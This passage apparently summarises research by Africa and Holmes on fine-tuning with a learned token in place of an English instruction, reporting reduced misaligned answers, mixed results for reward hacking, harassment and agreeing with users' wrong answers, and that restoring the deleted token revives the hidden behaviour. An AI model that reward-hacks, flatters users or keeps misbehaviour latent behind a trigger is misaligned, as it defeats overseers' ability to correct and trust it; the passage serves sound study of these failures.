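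As a remedy, Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with a new token. They first teach the frozen model what the token means, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad behaviour. They then fine-tune the model with the token as the label, and delete the token before release so users can't type it. Given the English instruction, the resulting model produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. The method also worked for reward hacks but failed for harassment and for agreeing with users' wrong answers. The bad behaviour returned when they put the deleted token back, so training had hidden it without removing it.
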